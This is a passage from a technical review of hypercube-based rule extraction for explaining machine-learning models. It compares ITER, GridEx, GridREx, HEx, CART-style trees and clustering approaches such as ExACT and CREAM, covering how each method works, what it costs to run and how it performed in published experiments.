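Suppose a network has 10 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a single box grows from a point in steps of 0.05 until it fills the whole space. The box needs 20 merges per feature, or 200 in all. Each iteration has up to 20 candidates, two per feature, so the run evaluates up to 4,000 candidates and discards all but 200. If every evaluation takes 100 queries, the run needs up to 400,000 predictions, which a small network can compute quickly. In general, one box in n features with step s needs n/s merges and up to 2n²/s evaluations, so doubling the number of features quadruples the work. A grid with the same resolution would have 20¹⁰ cells, or about 10 trillion, so growing a box covers a lot of space with relatively little computation if the network's output is nearly constant there.

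ITER needs much more computation when the output varies and many boxes are required. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Workflows for Hypercube- and Clustering-based Knowledge Extractors*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2023) object that ITER merges only one candidate per iteration, throws the others away, and then builds most of them again unchanged. With ten boxes in ten features, there are up to 200 candidates, and 180 of them belong to boxes that did not grow in the last round. Storing those results would avoid most of the repeated work. For a single box, the repetition is only approximate, because growing the box along one feature slightly lengthens its candidates along the other nine. The program then has to update 18 of the 20 candidates, although it can reuse the points it has already queried.

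Storing results doesn't reduce the number of boxes, though. A box that spans half the range of each of 10 features covers only 1/1,024 of the space. If the network's output changes halfway along every feature, covering the whole space takes 1,024 boxes of that size, which is more rules than a reader would want.

### The experiments

Huysmans and colleagues compared ITER's rules with CART regression trees and various other techniques and reported that the rules performed well. According to Sabbatini and colleagues, they did so whether measured against the recorded values or the black box's outputs.

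Sabbatini and colleagues ran their own implementation of ITER on ARTI1, one of the original data sets, which is artificial and has two features. They used 1,000 rows, half of them for testing, and a neural network with a mean absolute error of 0.01. They started from one box, set θ to 0.2, and doubled the default step to 0.1 to save time. Averaged over ten runs, ITER took 26 iterations and produced four boxes that covered the whole space. Measured against the network, the rules had a mean absolute error of 0.04 and an R² of 0.92. (R² compares a model's squared errors with those of always predicting the mean, and a perfect match scores 1.) A CART tree with four leaves did better, with an error of 0.01 and an R² of 0.99.

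ARTI1 is a very easy data set for box rules. GridEx also got an error of 0.01 by cutting each feature once, in the middle, so the function must be almost constant in each quarter of the square, like the house prices in the 25-iteration run above. ITER found the right four regions, a modest achievement on such simple data, but its error was four times CART's. Misplaced edges, like the one at 0.53, are a likely reason. ITER did worse on five larger tables with 4 to 11 features, and on four of them it reached the limit of 600 iterations.

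### Other objections

ITER's starting positions are random, so two runs on the same network can give different rules. This matters more for an explanation than for a prediction. If two auditors examine the same loan model and one finds an income limit of 900 while the other finds 950, at least one of those limits comes from ITER's starting point rather than from the model. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the limit is still arbitrary.

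ITER also doesn't distinguish between regions with many training cases and regions with none. The similarity test can even favour empty regions, since a network may well return nearly the same output over a large area where it had no training data. In Sabbatini and colleagues' experiment on power-plant measurements, only 16 of the 329 boxes contained any training cases, and the boxes still left about 9% of the test cases uncovered.

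Rules with constant outputs approximate a slope poorly. Linear formulas would fix this, but they can add a coefficient for every feature to each rule. ITER also can't handle categorical features directly, because it expands boxes in numeric steps, and a step of 0.05 from "married" towards "divorced" has no meaning.

Huysmans and colleagues recommend trial and error for problems with the settings. Sabbatini and colleagues say that in practice this often means trading off running time, number of rules and accuracy. The user also has to run the whole extraction several times and decide which of the resulting rule lists to believe.

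### Guiding growth by the data

Sabbatini and Calegari propose making box growth depend on the density of the training data. They illustrate why with stock-market data from Istanbul, where the two most relevant features are the returns of a British and a European share index. In their sketch, the cases form three groups, at the bottom left, in the middle and at the top right. This fits the two indices' usual tendency to rise and fall together. The other two corners, where one market rises sharply and the other falls, are nearly empty. A box that starts in one of those corners can take many iterations to reach any data.

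Sabbatini and Calegari want boxes to start where the data are dense and grow towards other dense regions, while still accounting for how similar the outputs are. They reject the more obvious fix of starting each box at a randomly chosen training case as insufficient, because that case may be an outlier.

For example, suppose θ is 5 and two candidates pass the test. One differs from its box by 2 and contains no training cases, and the other differs by 4 and contains 60. ITER merges the first, while a density-guided version would merge the second, which puts 60 more cases under a rule and makes that rule only slightly less uniform. If the iteration limit then ends the run early, few future cases are likely to fall in most of the uncovered regions.

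The proposal is sensible, but Sabbatini and Calegari don't test it in their 2023 paper. They give no formula for weighing density against similarity and leave the implementation to future work. Using density as a guide also leaves the unusual cases that an auditor may care about until last. They do outline a full bottom-up procedure, which would cluster the data and then draw a box around each cluster. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) had already used boxes around clusters to describe the data a model classifies as normal.

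### Later methods

ITER's direct successor is Minerva, from 2007. Martens and colleagues summarise it as sequential covering plus iterative growing. Sequential covering means learning one rule, removing the cases it covers, and repeating this on the rest. The rules may overlap, so the algorithm sorts them by accuracy, and the first rule that matches a new case determines the prediction.

Allowing boxes to overlap solves the pinwheel problem. The bottom box can grow upward across part of the left one, and the order of the rules determines which one applies in the overlap. But readers can no longer understand the later rules on their own.

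Martens and colleagues count ITER as sequential covering too, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) says it learns one rule at a time. This description is loose because ITER works on several rules at once when it has several starting boxes, and its boxes never overlap. Martens and colleagues also list ITER as suitable for classification, although the original paper presents it as a regression method.

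More recent work has partly given up the aim of covering everything. Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Hierarchical Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors*, list incomplete coverage among the recurring drawbacks that researchers overlook or handle badly. Chen and colleagues (2024), by contrast, propose regional rule extraction, which looks for rules only for a part of the data that the user has chosen, such as the positive class. This is expected to produce more accurate rules and give more control over how many there are and how many cases each one covers. A bank that only wants to know when its model refuses a loan may not need rules for the approvals. Regional extraction isn't necessarily bottom-up, but it deliberately leaves gaps in the rest of the space.

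*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) presents RaMiCo, a method that starts from individual points, as ITER does, but doesn't grow boxes around them. RaMiCo pairs a case from one class with a case from another and copies one feature value at a time from the second case to the first. Whenever the copied value changes the black box's prediction, RaMiCo records the change. It then averages the records for each feature and pair of classes. In one example, three records become the rule that the class changes from 0 to 1 when age rises from about 30 to about 35.

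ITER starts from random points, whereas RaMiCo can start from random cases, cases close to the boundary between two classes, or cases typical of their class. RaMiCo also gives each rule a plausibility score, which is low if the altered cases look unlike the real data. Both ideas would suit a box-growing algorithm, because starting from typical cases would put the first boxes where the data are, and a plausibility score would help readers spot rules for nearly empty regions. However, RaMiCo's rules describe which feature changes tend to alter the prediction, while a box rule gives the prediction throughout a region.

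## Splitting the whole space, or top-down extraction

A top-down extractor starts with the surrounding box and divides it until the network's output varies little within each piece. Because the pieces come from dividing one box, they can't block each other's growth and leave gaps, as ITER's boxes can. Decision trees have worked this way since the 1980s, placing each cut where it most improves the fit. GridEx, which Sabbatini and colleagues designed in 2021 to fix ITER's faults, instead cuts features into equal slices.

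### How GridEx works

GridEx is a pedagogical method for regression with numerical features. It takes a trained network and the training data and works in rounds:

1. Find the surrounding box.
2. Cut every feature of the box into p equal slices, which gives a grid of smaller boxes.
3. Discard the boxes that contain no training cases.
4. Add m random points to each remaining box and query the network on them.
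5. Compute the standard deviation of the network's outputs in each box. If it is at most θ, keep the box. If it is larger, mark the box for further cutting.
6. Merge neighbouring boxes among those kept, starting with the pair whose union has the smallest standard deviation, for as long as the union stays within θ.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 inside each marked box, for at most n rounds. Boxes that are still above θ after the last round become rules anyway.

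Each rule predicts the mean output in its box. The user chooses n, θ, m and a value of p for each round. Sabbatini and colleagues found that m hardly matters (they used 15), that one or two rounds are usually enough, and that p should be 2 or 3.

The spread test in step 5 improves on ITER, which compares only means. A region where the output jumps between 0 and 100 can pass ITER's test, but the output's standard deviation there is about 50, so GridEx cuts the region again under any sensible θ.

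In the published pseudocode, GridEx merges boxes only if it cut them from the same parent in the same round. If the first cut runs through a region where the network's output is constant, and GridEx then has to cut both sides again, the pieces on either side of the old cut stay separate. Two boxes must also share a whole face for their union to be a box, though the pseudocode only requires them to be "adjacent".

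### Slices of 2, 3 and 2

Sabbatini and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a data set with two features. They use three rounds, with 2, 3 and 2 slices per feature, set θ to 2.0 and leave out the merging step.

| Round | Box to cut | New boxes | Empty, discarded | Kept | Marked for cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surrounding box | 4 | 2 | 1 (standard deviation 1.5) | 1 (standard deviation 2.1) |
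| 2 | The box marked in round 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | The box marked in round 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The run ends with five rules. One covers a quarter of the surrounding box, three cover 1/36 each, and the last covers 1/144. Together they cover 49/144 of the box, or about 34%. The other 66% holds no training cases, and a new case that falls there gets no prediction.

Four of the five rules exist because one box had a standard deviation of 2.1, just above the limit θ of 2.0. If θ had been 2.2, GridEx would have stopped after the first round with two rules.

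The pseudocode also has a mistake that would change the result. It adds the random points from step 4 to the data set, so in the next round a box containing only random points would count as occupied. The example counts only real cases, which is clearly the intention.

### The number of boxes

Splitting each of k features into p slices makes pᵏ boxes per round. Two slices per feature give 4 boxes for two features, 256 for eight and 2,048 for eleven. With eleven features, three slices per feature give 177,147 boxes.

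GridEx cuts in rounds to limit the number of boxes. Two rounds of two slices per feature can produce boxes as small as one round of four, but the second round only cuts boxes that failed the spread test. With eleven features, one round of four slices immediately makes about 4.2 million boxes. Sabbatini and colleagues report that the two settings predict equally well but that the single round leaves far more boxes.

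Discarding empty boxes helps, and there can never be more occupied boxes than training cases, but that limit is still high. One of the data sets has eleven measurements for each of 6,497 wines, about 5,200 of which are used for training. If those 5,200 wines were spread evenly over 2,048 boxes, each box would hold two or three.

Adaptive slicing reduces the number of boxes further by cutting important features more finely than unimportant ones. The user supplies a relevance score for each feature, scaled so that the highest is 1, and a rule that sets the number of slices for each score. One suggested rule is one slice (no cut) for scores below 0.1, two slices up to 0.65, and three above that. Suppose one of eleven features gets three slices, three get two, and the other seven get one. The first round then makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 boxes instead of 2,048. The seven uncut features also disappear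 from the rules.

The weak point of adaptive slicing is its relevance score. Sabbatini and colleagues compute it with `f_regression`, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. The function scores each feature separately by its linear correlation with the output, although they describe it as choosing features one after another. Electricity use is high on both cold and hot days, so its correlation with temperature can be close to zero. Adaptive slicing could then leave temperature uncut, even though it is the feature that matters most. The score can be replaced with any other relevance measure, and probably should be for a network with curved effects.

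Equal slices have their own problem, because their boundaries depend on the most extreme cases. If the houses in a data set range from 40 to 300 square metres, two equal slices meet at 170. Adding one mansion of 560 square metres moves the boundary to 300, so every ordinary house falls in the same slice.

### GridREx and linear outputs

If each box has a constant output, the rules can only approximate a slope as a series of steps. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) introduced GridREx, which cuts the space as GridEx does but fits a linear formula to the network's outputs in each box. For example, a rule might predict a price of 50,000 plus 2,000 per square metre for houses within a certain range.

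The spread test has to change too, since the outputs along a steep slope vary a lot even when a line fits them perfectly. GridREx therefore uses θ to limit the mean absolute error between the formula and the network on the cases in the box. It also adds random points only where a box holds fewer than m cases.

Two neighbouring boxes merge if a single formula for both has an error of at most θ. The general model's test for linear formulas almost never allows a merger, but this one allows mergers that lose a little accuracy.

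In the published example, with two features, two slices and θ = 1, the first round leaves one empty box and three with errors of 0.53, 0.93 and 1.48. GridREx keeps the first two of these three and cuts the last one again, into pieces with errors of 0.46, 0.79 and 1.36. The worst piece has an error only slightly lower than that of the box it came from, so smaller boxes don't guarantee a good fit when the cuts are in arbitrary places.

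Linear formulas can greatly reduce the number of rules, but they make each rule longer. With eleven features, a rule can have eleven coefficients as well as its interval conditions.

### HEx and nested boxes

GridEx and GridREx leave gaps wherever they discard an empty box. HEx, which Sabbatini and Calegari published in 2025, closes these gaps by letting small boxes sit inside larger ones. It works for both classification and regression, and outputs class labels, constants or linear formulas.

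HEx puts its rules in an ordered list, with the innermost boxes first. A case inside both a small box and the larger one around it follows the small box's rule, so the larger box's rule applies only to the difference box, the region outside the small box. The last rule is a default with no conditions, so every case gets a prediction. If the other boxes leave some of the space uncovered, the default comes from the surrounding box. HEx also keeps empty boxes while cutting. It fills them with random points, queries the network at those points and merges the boxes with their neighbours if it can.

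After each cut, HEx decides which of the smaller boxes deserve a rule. It compares each one with the nearest larger box that has already earned a rule. In classification, a small box passes if the network's most common answer inside it differs from the larger box's answer. In regression, it passes if

e_outer − e_inner > 0.6 θ

where e_inner is the error inside the small box and e_outer is the error in the rest of the larger one. If the box fails, HEx drops it, and the larger box's rule covers its cases.

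Sabbatini and Calegari show this on an artificial data set with θ = 0.5, so the difference must exceed 0.3. The first round gives three rules with an average error of 0.73. In the second round, HEx finds a strip with an error of 0.17 inside a box where the rest has an error of 0.82, and a corner with 0.80 where the rest has 1.23. The differences are 0.65 and 0.43, both above 0.3. The second round leaves five rules with an average error of 0.61.

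The pseudocode doesn't specify how HEx measures e_outer, and the choice can greatly change the extracted rules. Suppose each rule predicts a constant, and the network returns 0 in the left half of a box and 100 in the right half. If HEx fits a new constant to the rest of the box, e_outer and e_inner are both 0, so neither half passes and one rule predicts 50 everywhere. If HEx instead uses the larger box's own prediction of 50, which is the only version that makes sense, e_outer is 50 and both halves pass.

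### HEx's experiments

Sabbatini and Calegari tested classification on the Adult data, which has 48,842 rows and 14 features and is used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The three black boxes were a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), a gradient-boosting model (which adds up the outputs of many small trees) and a single decision tree. None was a neural network. The scores below are F1 scores against the recorded incomes. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds, with a maximum of 1.

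| Extractor | Rules | F1, boosting | F1, forest | F1, single tree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| GridEx | 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| CART, one cut | 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% |
| CART, at most three leaves | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| CART, depth 2 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| ITER | about 8 | 0.63–0.66 | (same range) | (same range) | 79–86% |

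HEx did as well as GridEx with one fewer rule, and clearly better than a one-cut tree on two of the three models. A tree with three leaves did slightly better than HEx. The differences are small, and the scores measure the rules against the data, so they don't show how closely the rules match the black boxes.

The paper's sample rules for this data set predict a high income if `education-num` is above 13, meaning a master's, professional or doctoral degree, and a low income otherwise. The rules are easy to read, but they probably describe incomes in general more than anything specific to one of the models. HEx got the same score with two rules from each of the three models, which supports this interpretation.

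For regression, they used six data sets from StairwAI, a European research project, with decision trees as the black boxes:

| Data set | CART, 4 rules | GridEx, 2 rules | GridREx, 2 rules | HEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 (2 rules) |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 (2 rules) |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.99 (2 rules) |
| 4 | 0.88 | −1.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 (2 rules) |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 (1 rule) |
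| 6 | 0.09 | −1.11 | −0.19 | −0.19 (2 rules) |

The numbers are R² scores. HEx matched GridREx on every data set and used one fewer rule on one of them, so nesting added very little here. Nearly all of their advantage over CART and GridEx comes from the linear formulas. On the last data set, HEx and GridREx did worse than always predicting the mean.

### Decision trees as extractors

To grow a tree from the network's outputs, CART (1984) tries every feature and every cut point at each step and chooses the cut that leaves the least variation within the two sides, weighted by the number of cases in each. The usual measures of variation are the variance for regression and the Gini index for classification (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Random Forests*). The Gini index is the chance that two random cases from a box belong to different classes.

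The house-price network from ITER's 25-iteration run predicts prices of 100,000 and 200,000 for remote houses and 400,000 and 700,000 for central ones. With prices in thousands, their variance is 52,500. Splitting them by nearness to the centre reduces the average variance within the two halves to 12,500, while splitting by size reduces it only to 42,500. CART therefore splits by nearness first, then splits each half by size, which gives four exact rules.

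GridEx finds the same rules in one round if both boundaries are in the middle. Suppose the boundary for size is at 0.55 instead. GridEx with two slices cuts at 0.5, then at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and after each round one slice still contains houses from both sides of the boundary. CART needs only one cut, which it puts between the closest cases on either side of 0.55.

One advantage of grids over CART is that they cut several features at once. Suppose a network returns 100 when exactly one of two features is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Wherever CART makes its first cut, both sides are an even mixture of 0 and 100, so no first cut reduces the variance and CART has no basis for choosing one. GridEx cuts both features and separates the four quarters in one round. Adaptive slicing can lose this advantage, because neither feature correlates with the output and both may go uncut.

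CART is greedy, so it takes the best next cut without looking ahead. This is usually justified by the difficulty of finding the best whole tree, but *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction (2025)* lists exact algorithms for that problem developed since 2017. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization (2026)* points out that such solvers could build surrogates directly, using the black box's outputs in place of the labels.

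A tree grown only from the training data runs short of cases as it gets deeper, which is why TREPAN invents extra ones. At each node, the invented cases have to satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root. To find the node with the most fidelity to gain, Craven and Shavlik score each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A node with 40% of the cases and 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One with 10% of the cases and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. GridEx has no such ranking and refines every box above θ, however few cases it holds.

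TREPAN turns a node into a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all cases there belong to one class, and it stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes. On the protein-coding data, its trees had 10 internal nodes on average, while C4.5's had 155. These counts overstate the difference in readability, because one of TREPAN's "at least m of these n" tests can contain many conditions. If every condition is counted, TREPAN's trees averaged 36 and C4.5's 155. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees were slightly longer than C4.5's by the same measure (20.8 conditions against 17.5).

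TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can invent unlikely combinations, such as a tall toddler. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and draw new cases from that mixture. The conditions leading to a tree node form a box, and their method can draw cases inside the box directly. An older method, born-again trees, draws cases from the whole distribution and throws away those outside the box. If the box holds 0.1% of the distribution, getting 1,000 usable cases this way takes about a million draws.

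Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART on twelve problems and got higher fidelity on all of them. Five of the black boxes were neural networks trained on small tables:

| Data set (rows) | Measure | Their trees | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569) | F1, higher is better | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology (366) | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
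| Car fuel economy (398) | squared error, lower is better | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades (382) | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The improvements are consistent but mostly modest. Extra queries also make the trees more stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, a random forest, and counted how often two trees had the same cut in the same place. The share was 52% with 2,000 samples per node and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for born-again trees. Bastani and colleagues also proved that with enough samples the extracted tree converges to the greedy tree for infinite data, which may still be a poor description of the black box.

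*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers (2024)* presents TREPAC as a successor to earlier tree extractors for models with two output classes. TREPAC calculates how many queries it needs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for guaranteeing that, with high probability, a learned model's error stays below a chosen limit.

Trees can have linear formulas in their leaves too. SLIM fits a formula on each side of every possible cut and picks the cut with the smallest total error. It can choose where to cut, as CART does, but its outputs are linear like those of GridREx. In a November 2026 comparison of twelve methods by Mairhöfer and colleagues, SLIM came closest to the black box on 23 of 28 regression data sets, the largest with 577,601 rows. Every leaf had to hold at least 10% of the training cases, so the trees stayed small. However, the black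 boxes were all random forests, and the comparison included none of the box extractors.

### The 2021 comparison

Sabbatini and colleagues ran ITER, GridEx and CART on neural networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on six data sets. CART's trees had a maximum depth of twice the number of features, so that no rule had more conditions than a box. In the table, R² measures agreement with the network on test cases, and the number in brackets is how many ITER boxes contain at least one training case.

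| Data set (features, rows) | ITER rules | GridEx rules | CART rules | ITER R² | GridEx R² | CART R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTI1, artificial (2; 1,000) | 4 (4) | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Power plant (4; 9,568) | 329 (16) | 18 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Airfoil noise (5; 1,503) | 113 (64) | 38 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Energy efficiency (8; 768) | 55 (25) | 13 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
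| Gas turbine (10; 36,733) | 44 (14) | 41 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Wine quality (11; 6,497) | 23 (11) | 12 | 15 | −0.12 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

GridEx's predictions were closer to the network's than ITER's were on all six data sets. GridEx also left at most 1.3% of test cases without a prediction, while ITER left 1.7% to 9.1% on the five real data sets.

GridEx's rule counts are less impressive when ITER's empty boxes are left out. On the power-plant data, GridEx made 18 boxes and ITER made 329, but a simple filter could have removed all but 16 of ITER's. Without the empty boxes, GridEx has fewer rules than ITER on two data sets, the same number on one and more on three. These figures come from Sabbatini and colleagues, but they don't support the group's claim that GridEx needs no more rules than ITER or CART in almost all cases, even if one ignores ITER's empty boxes.

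The settings also favoured GridEx. It used adaptive slicing on all five real data sets, with cut-offs chosen for each, while ITER kept the same step and iteration limit throughout. The two algorithms also used different values of θ, which has a different meaning in each.

CART had a higher R² than GridEx on the four data sets where their scores differ. On wine quality, CART scored 0.71 with 15 leaves and GridEx scored 0.46 with 12 rules. Three extra rules don't seem enough to explain that gap, and the placement of the cuts is a more likely reason. On the power-plant data, CART matched GridEx's R² with three fewer rules. GridEx's best result was on energy efficiency, where it scored 0.98 with 13 rules and CART scored 0.99 with 40 leaves. Even there, CART's mean absolute error against the network was less than half of GridEx's (0.59 against 1.23).

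GridEx's 13 rules for the energy efficiency data cover only 9.7% of the surrounding box but include every test case, so they show which small part of the space the data occupy. A tree's rules don't show where the data end, because they cover the whole space.

### The StairwAI comparison

In 2022 Sabbatini and Calegari compared GridREx with GridEx, ITER and CART on six StairwAI data sets, each with 12,100 rows. They tuned GridEx and GridREx with PEDRO, a program that searches for good settings, tuned ITER by hand, and limited CART to four leaves. Each entry gives the number of rules and the mean absolute error against the black box's predictions.

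| Data set (features) | GridREx | ITER | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5) | 3 rules, 1.5 | 76 rules, 7.2 | 5 rules, 14.6 | 4 rules, 14.6 |
| 2 (1) | 5 rules, 3.3 | 20 rules, 4.3 | 5 rules, 14.7 | 4 rules, 17.5 |
| 3 (1) | 5 rules, 6.7 | 14 rules, 7.5 | 5 rules, 14.9 | 4 rules, 12.9 |
| 4 (5) | 4 rules, 21.9 | 83 rules, 21.4 | 5 rules, 28.3 | 4 rules, 26.1 |
| 5 (1) | 5 rules, 1.8 | 4 rules, 2.0 | 3 rules, 2.2 | 4 rules, 1.9 |
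| 6 (1) | 5 rules, 0.7 | 15 rules, 1.3 | 5 rules, 3.1 | 4 rules, 3.8 |

GridREx is clearly the best method overall on the six data sets. On the first, its three linear rules have about a tenth of the error that GridEx and CART reach with constant predictions. But Sabbatini and Calegari go too far when they conclude that it gives the fewest rules and the best predictions on every data set. CART has fewer rules on four of the six, and ITER has a slightly lower error on the fourth data set, though it uses 83 rules and leaves 9.6% of test cases without a prediction.

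CART and GridEx perform about equally well. CART has the lower error on three data sets, GridEx has the lower error on two, and they tie on one. CART also uses one fewer rule on five of the six. According to Sabbatini and Calegari, a tree with eight leaves would have come close to GridREx.

### Top-down against bottom-up

GridEx had a lower error than ITER on every data set in the 2021 comparison, but a higher one on every data set in the 2022 comparison. Most of this reversal comes from the number of rules. When constants approximate a steady slope along one feature, the error is inversely proportional to the number of intervals. On the second StairwAI data set, GridEx has an error of 14.7 with 5 rules, so with 20 rules it should have about 3.7. ITER's error with 20 rules is 4.3. For the other data sets with one feature, the same calculation gives GridEx errors of 5.3, 1.7 and 1.0, compared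 with ITER's 7.5, 2.0 and 1.3. These estimates are rough, since the real outputs may not be steady slopes, but they suggest that ITER had the lower error because it used more rules, and that its boxes were placed slightly worse than GridEx's.

With one feature, every box is an interval, so neither blocked boxes nor pᵏ grids can arise. The two data sets with five features are a better test of the methods' weaknesses. On these, ITER used 76 and 83 rules and still missed 6.3% and 9.6% of the test cases.

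Bottom-up growth can do well on easy data. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques*, extracted rules for the Iris flowers from a model that classifies each flower by its seven nearest neighbours. ITER's three rules matched the model on 97% of the flowers they covered. GridEx reached 96% with six rules and 90% with three. Each set of rules left 7% or 8% of the test flowers uncovered.

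The same chapter returns to the power-plant data, this time with a random forest as the black box. It reports an R² of 0.98 for GridEx with 3 rules and 0.93 for GridREx with 9. ITER scored lower than both, with 0.62 for 4 rules and 0.86 for 13. The GridEx and GridREx results look swapped. If an output is spread evenly over its range, three constants like GridEx's can account for at most 8/9 of its variance, an R² of 0.89, while three linear formulas like GridREx's could easily reach 0.98.

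Top-down extraction is also faster. Sabbatini and Calegari report that CART always finished within a second, while GridEx and GridREx finished within a second for fewer than ten boxes and took up to a minute for more than 500. ITER took up to several minutes unless it found fewer than six rules.

So, without clustering, top-down extraction is the better choice on all but very simple data. However, an ordinary CART tree is usually at least as faithful as GridEx for a similar number of rules, and it leaves no gaps. GridREx is the clearest success among the box methods because of its linear formulas, but a tree can have those as well. None of these comparisons includes both GridREx and a tree with linear leaves, such as SLIM, so they don't show whether equal slices have any advantage when both methods use linear formulas. Sabbatini and Calegari themselves suspect that equal slices are a serious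 weakness on lopsided data, and they list a different way of cutting as future work.

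## Clustering the data before drawing the boxes

ITER starts its boxes at random points, and GridEx cuts features into equal slices, so neither takes account of natural groups in the data. An extractor could first run a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, and then draw its boxes around the groups. Sabbatini and Calegari argued for this approach in *Clustering-Based Approaches for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* (2022). In 2023 they expanded the argument into two workflows and published the algorithms ExACT, CREAM and CReEPy.

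### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Rules with one interval per feature are the easiest kind to read, so the regions should be boxes.
2. The data fall into groups, and one label, constant or linear formula fits each group well.
3. Equal slices can put parts of several groups in the same box, where no single output fits.
4. Growth from random points can waste many iterations on regions with little or no data.
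5. A clustering algorithm finds the groups quickly.

If all five hold, an extractor that clusters first should get close to the ideal of one rule per group with very little error. The data would also determine the number of rules, and the extractor could handle the most populated groups first.

To illustrate premise 3, suppose a data set contains flats of 40 to 90 square metres and houses of 110 to 300. Dividing the full range into two equal slices puts the boundary at 170, and dividing it into three puts the boundaries at about 127 and 213. Either way, the smallest houses end up in a box with the flats. Four slices put a boundary at 105, in the gap between the groups, but only by chance. Sabbatini and Calegari show the same problem with three clusters in two dimensions, each with its own linear formula. Three separate boxes could enclose the clusters, but grids with two, three or four slices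 per feature all produce some mixed boxes.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one. Inputs can be similar in the data, yet the network may treat them differently. Sabbatini and Calegari's 2023 workflows rely on the distribution of the training data and need no knowledge of the black box. But their examples use "cluster" in two senses. In the stock-market data, clusters are groups of nearby cases, while in the wine data they are the output classes. Finding where each class occurs is already most of the extraction problem, so clustering in the second sense isn't a preliminary step.

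### Two workflows

The bottom-up workflow has five steps:

1. Cluster the data.
2. Draw a box around each cluster, or around part of it.
3. Refine the boxes, for example by enlarging them to cover more of the space.
4. Remove overlaps, or put the boxes in order so that each case belongs to only one.
5. Write each box as a rule and give it an output.

The top-down workflow starts from the surrounding box:

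1. Cluster the data.
2. Cut the space between clusters, and avoid cuts that divide a cluster.
3. Turn the resulting pieces into boxes that don't overlap.
4. Repeat these steps inside each box where the predictions need to improve.
5. Write the rules.

Sabbatini and Calegari list the difficulties of clustering first. The user may not know how many clusters to look for. A single outlier can stretch a box. Boxes can overlap even when their clusters don't, and one box may enclose several clusters. They suggest using nested clusters and difference boxes. If one cluster surrounds another, the inner cluster gets a box and the outer cluster gets the larger box minus the inner box.

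### ExACT

Sabbatini and Calegari, in *ExACT Explainable Clustering* (2023), put these suggestions into practice with two standard clustering methods. A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre, size and tilt of each. DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and leaves isolated ones over as outliers. ExACT starts with the surrounding box as its current box and works inwards:

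1. Fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters to the cases in the current box. Choose the number with the best BIC score, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.
2. Use DBSCAN to remove the outliers from each cluster.
3. Draw the smallest box around the rest of each cluster.
4. Discard any box identical to the current one, and choose the largest of the others by volume.
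5. Give the chosen box one rule and the difference box around it another.
6. If the error in the chosen box is above θ, repeat the process inside it, up to a maximum depth.

Each round adds one rule, so a depth of n gives at most n + 1 rules. The default depth is 2.

ExACT never divides a difference box, because Sabbatini and Calegari assume that it usually contains a single cluster. When it contains several, the result can be very poor. Suppose the data form four compact clusters on which the network returns 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the mixture finds all four, ExACT draws a box around the largest, measures no error there and stops, leaving the other three clusters to share one rule. ExACT does better when the data split in stages, as in the Iris table, where setosa stands apart from the other two species.

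The paper compares ExACT with six other clustering methods on six data sets. ExACT, spectral clustering and CLASSIX (an explainable method that groups nearby points and then merges the groups) did best, though none was best on every data set. However, ExACT uses the correct labels, which ordinary clustering algorithms don't use, to measure its error and decide whether to continue.

One of the paper's sample rules for the power-plant data can't be right. It gives the output as 499.9 − 2.2 × pressure − 0.3 × temperature − 0.1 × exhaust vacuum. Pressure in that box is always around 1,000, so the formula predicts an output of about −1,700. The coefficient of −2.2 would make sense for temperature, so the features are probably mislabeled.

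### CREAM

Sabbatini and Calegari (2023), in *Explainable Clustering with CREAM*, remove ExACT's main restriction by allowing further splits in difference boxes as well. A tree of depth d can then have up to 2ᵈ leaves instead of d + 1. Unlike ExACT, CREAM chooses the candidate box with the lowest average of two errors, one measured inside the box and the other in the rest of the current region. The search is greedy, like CART's.

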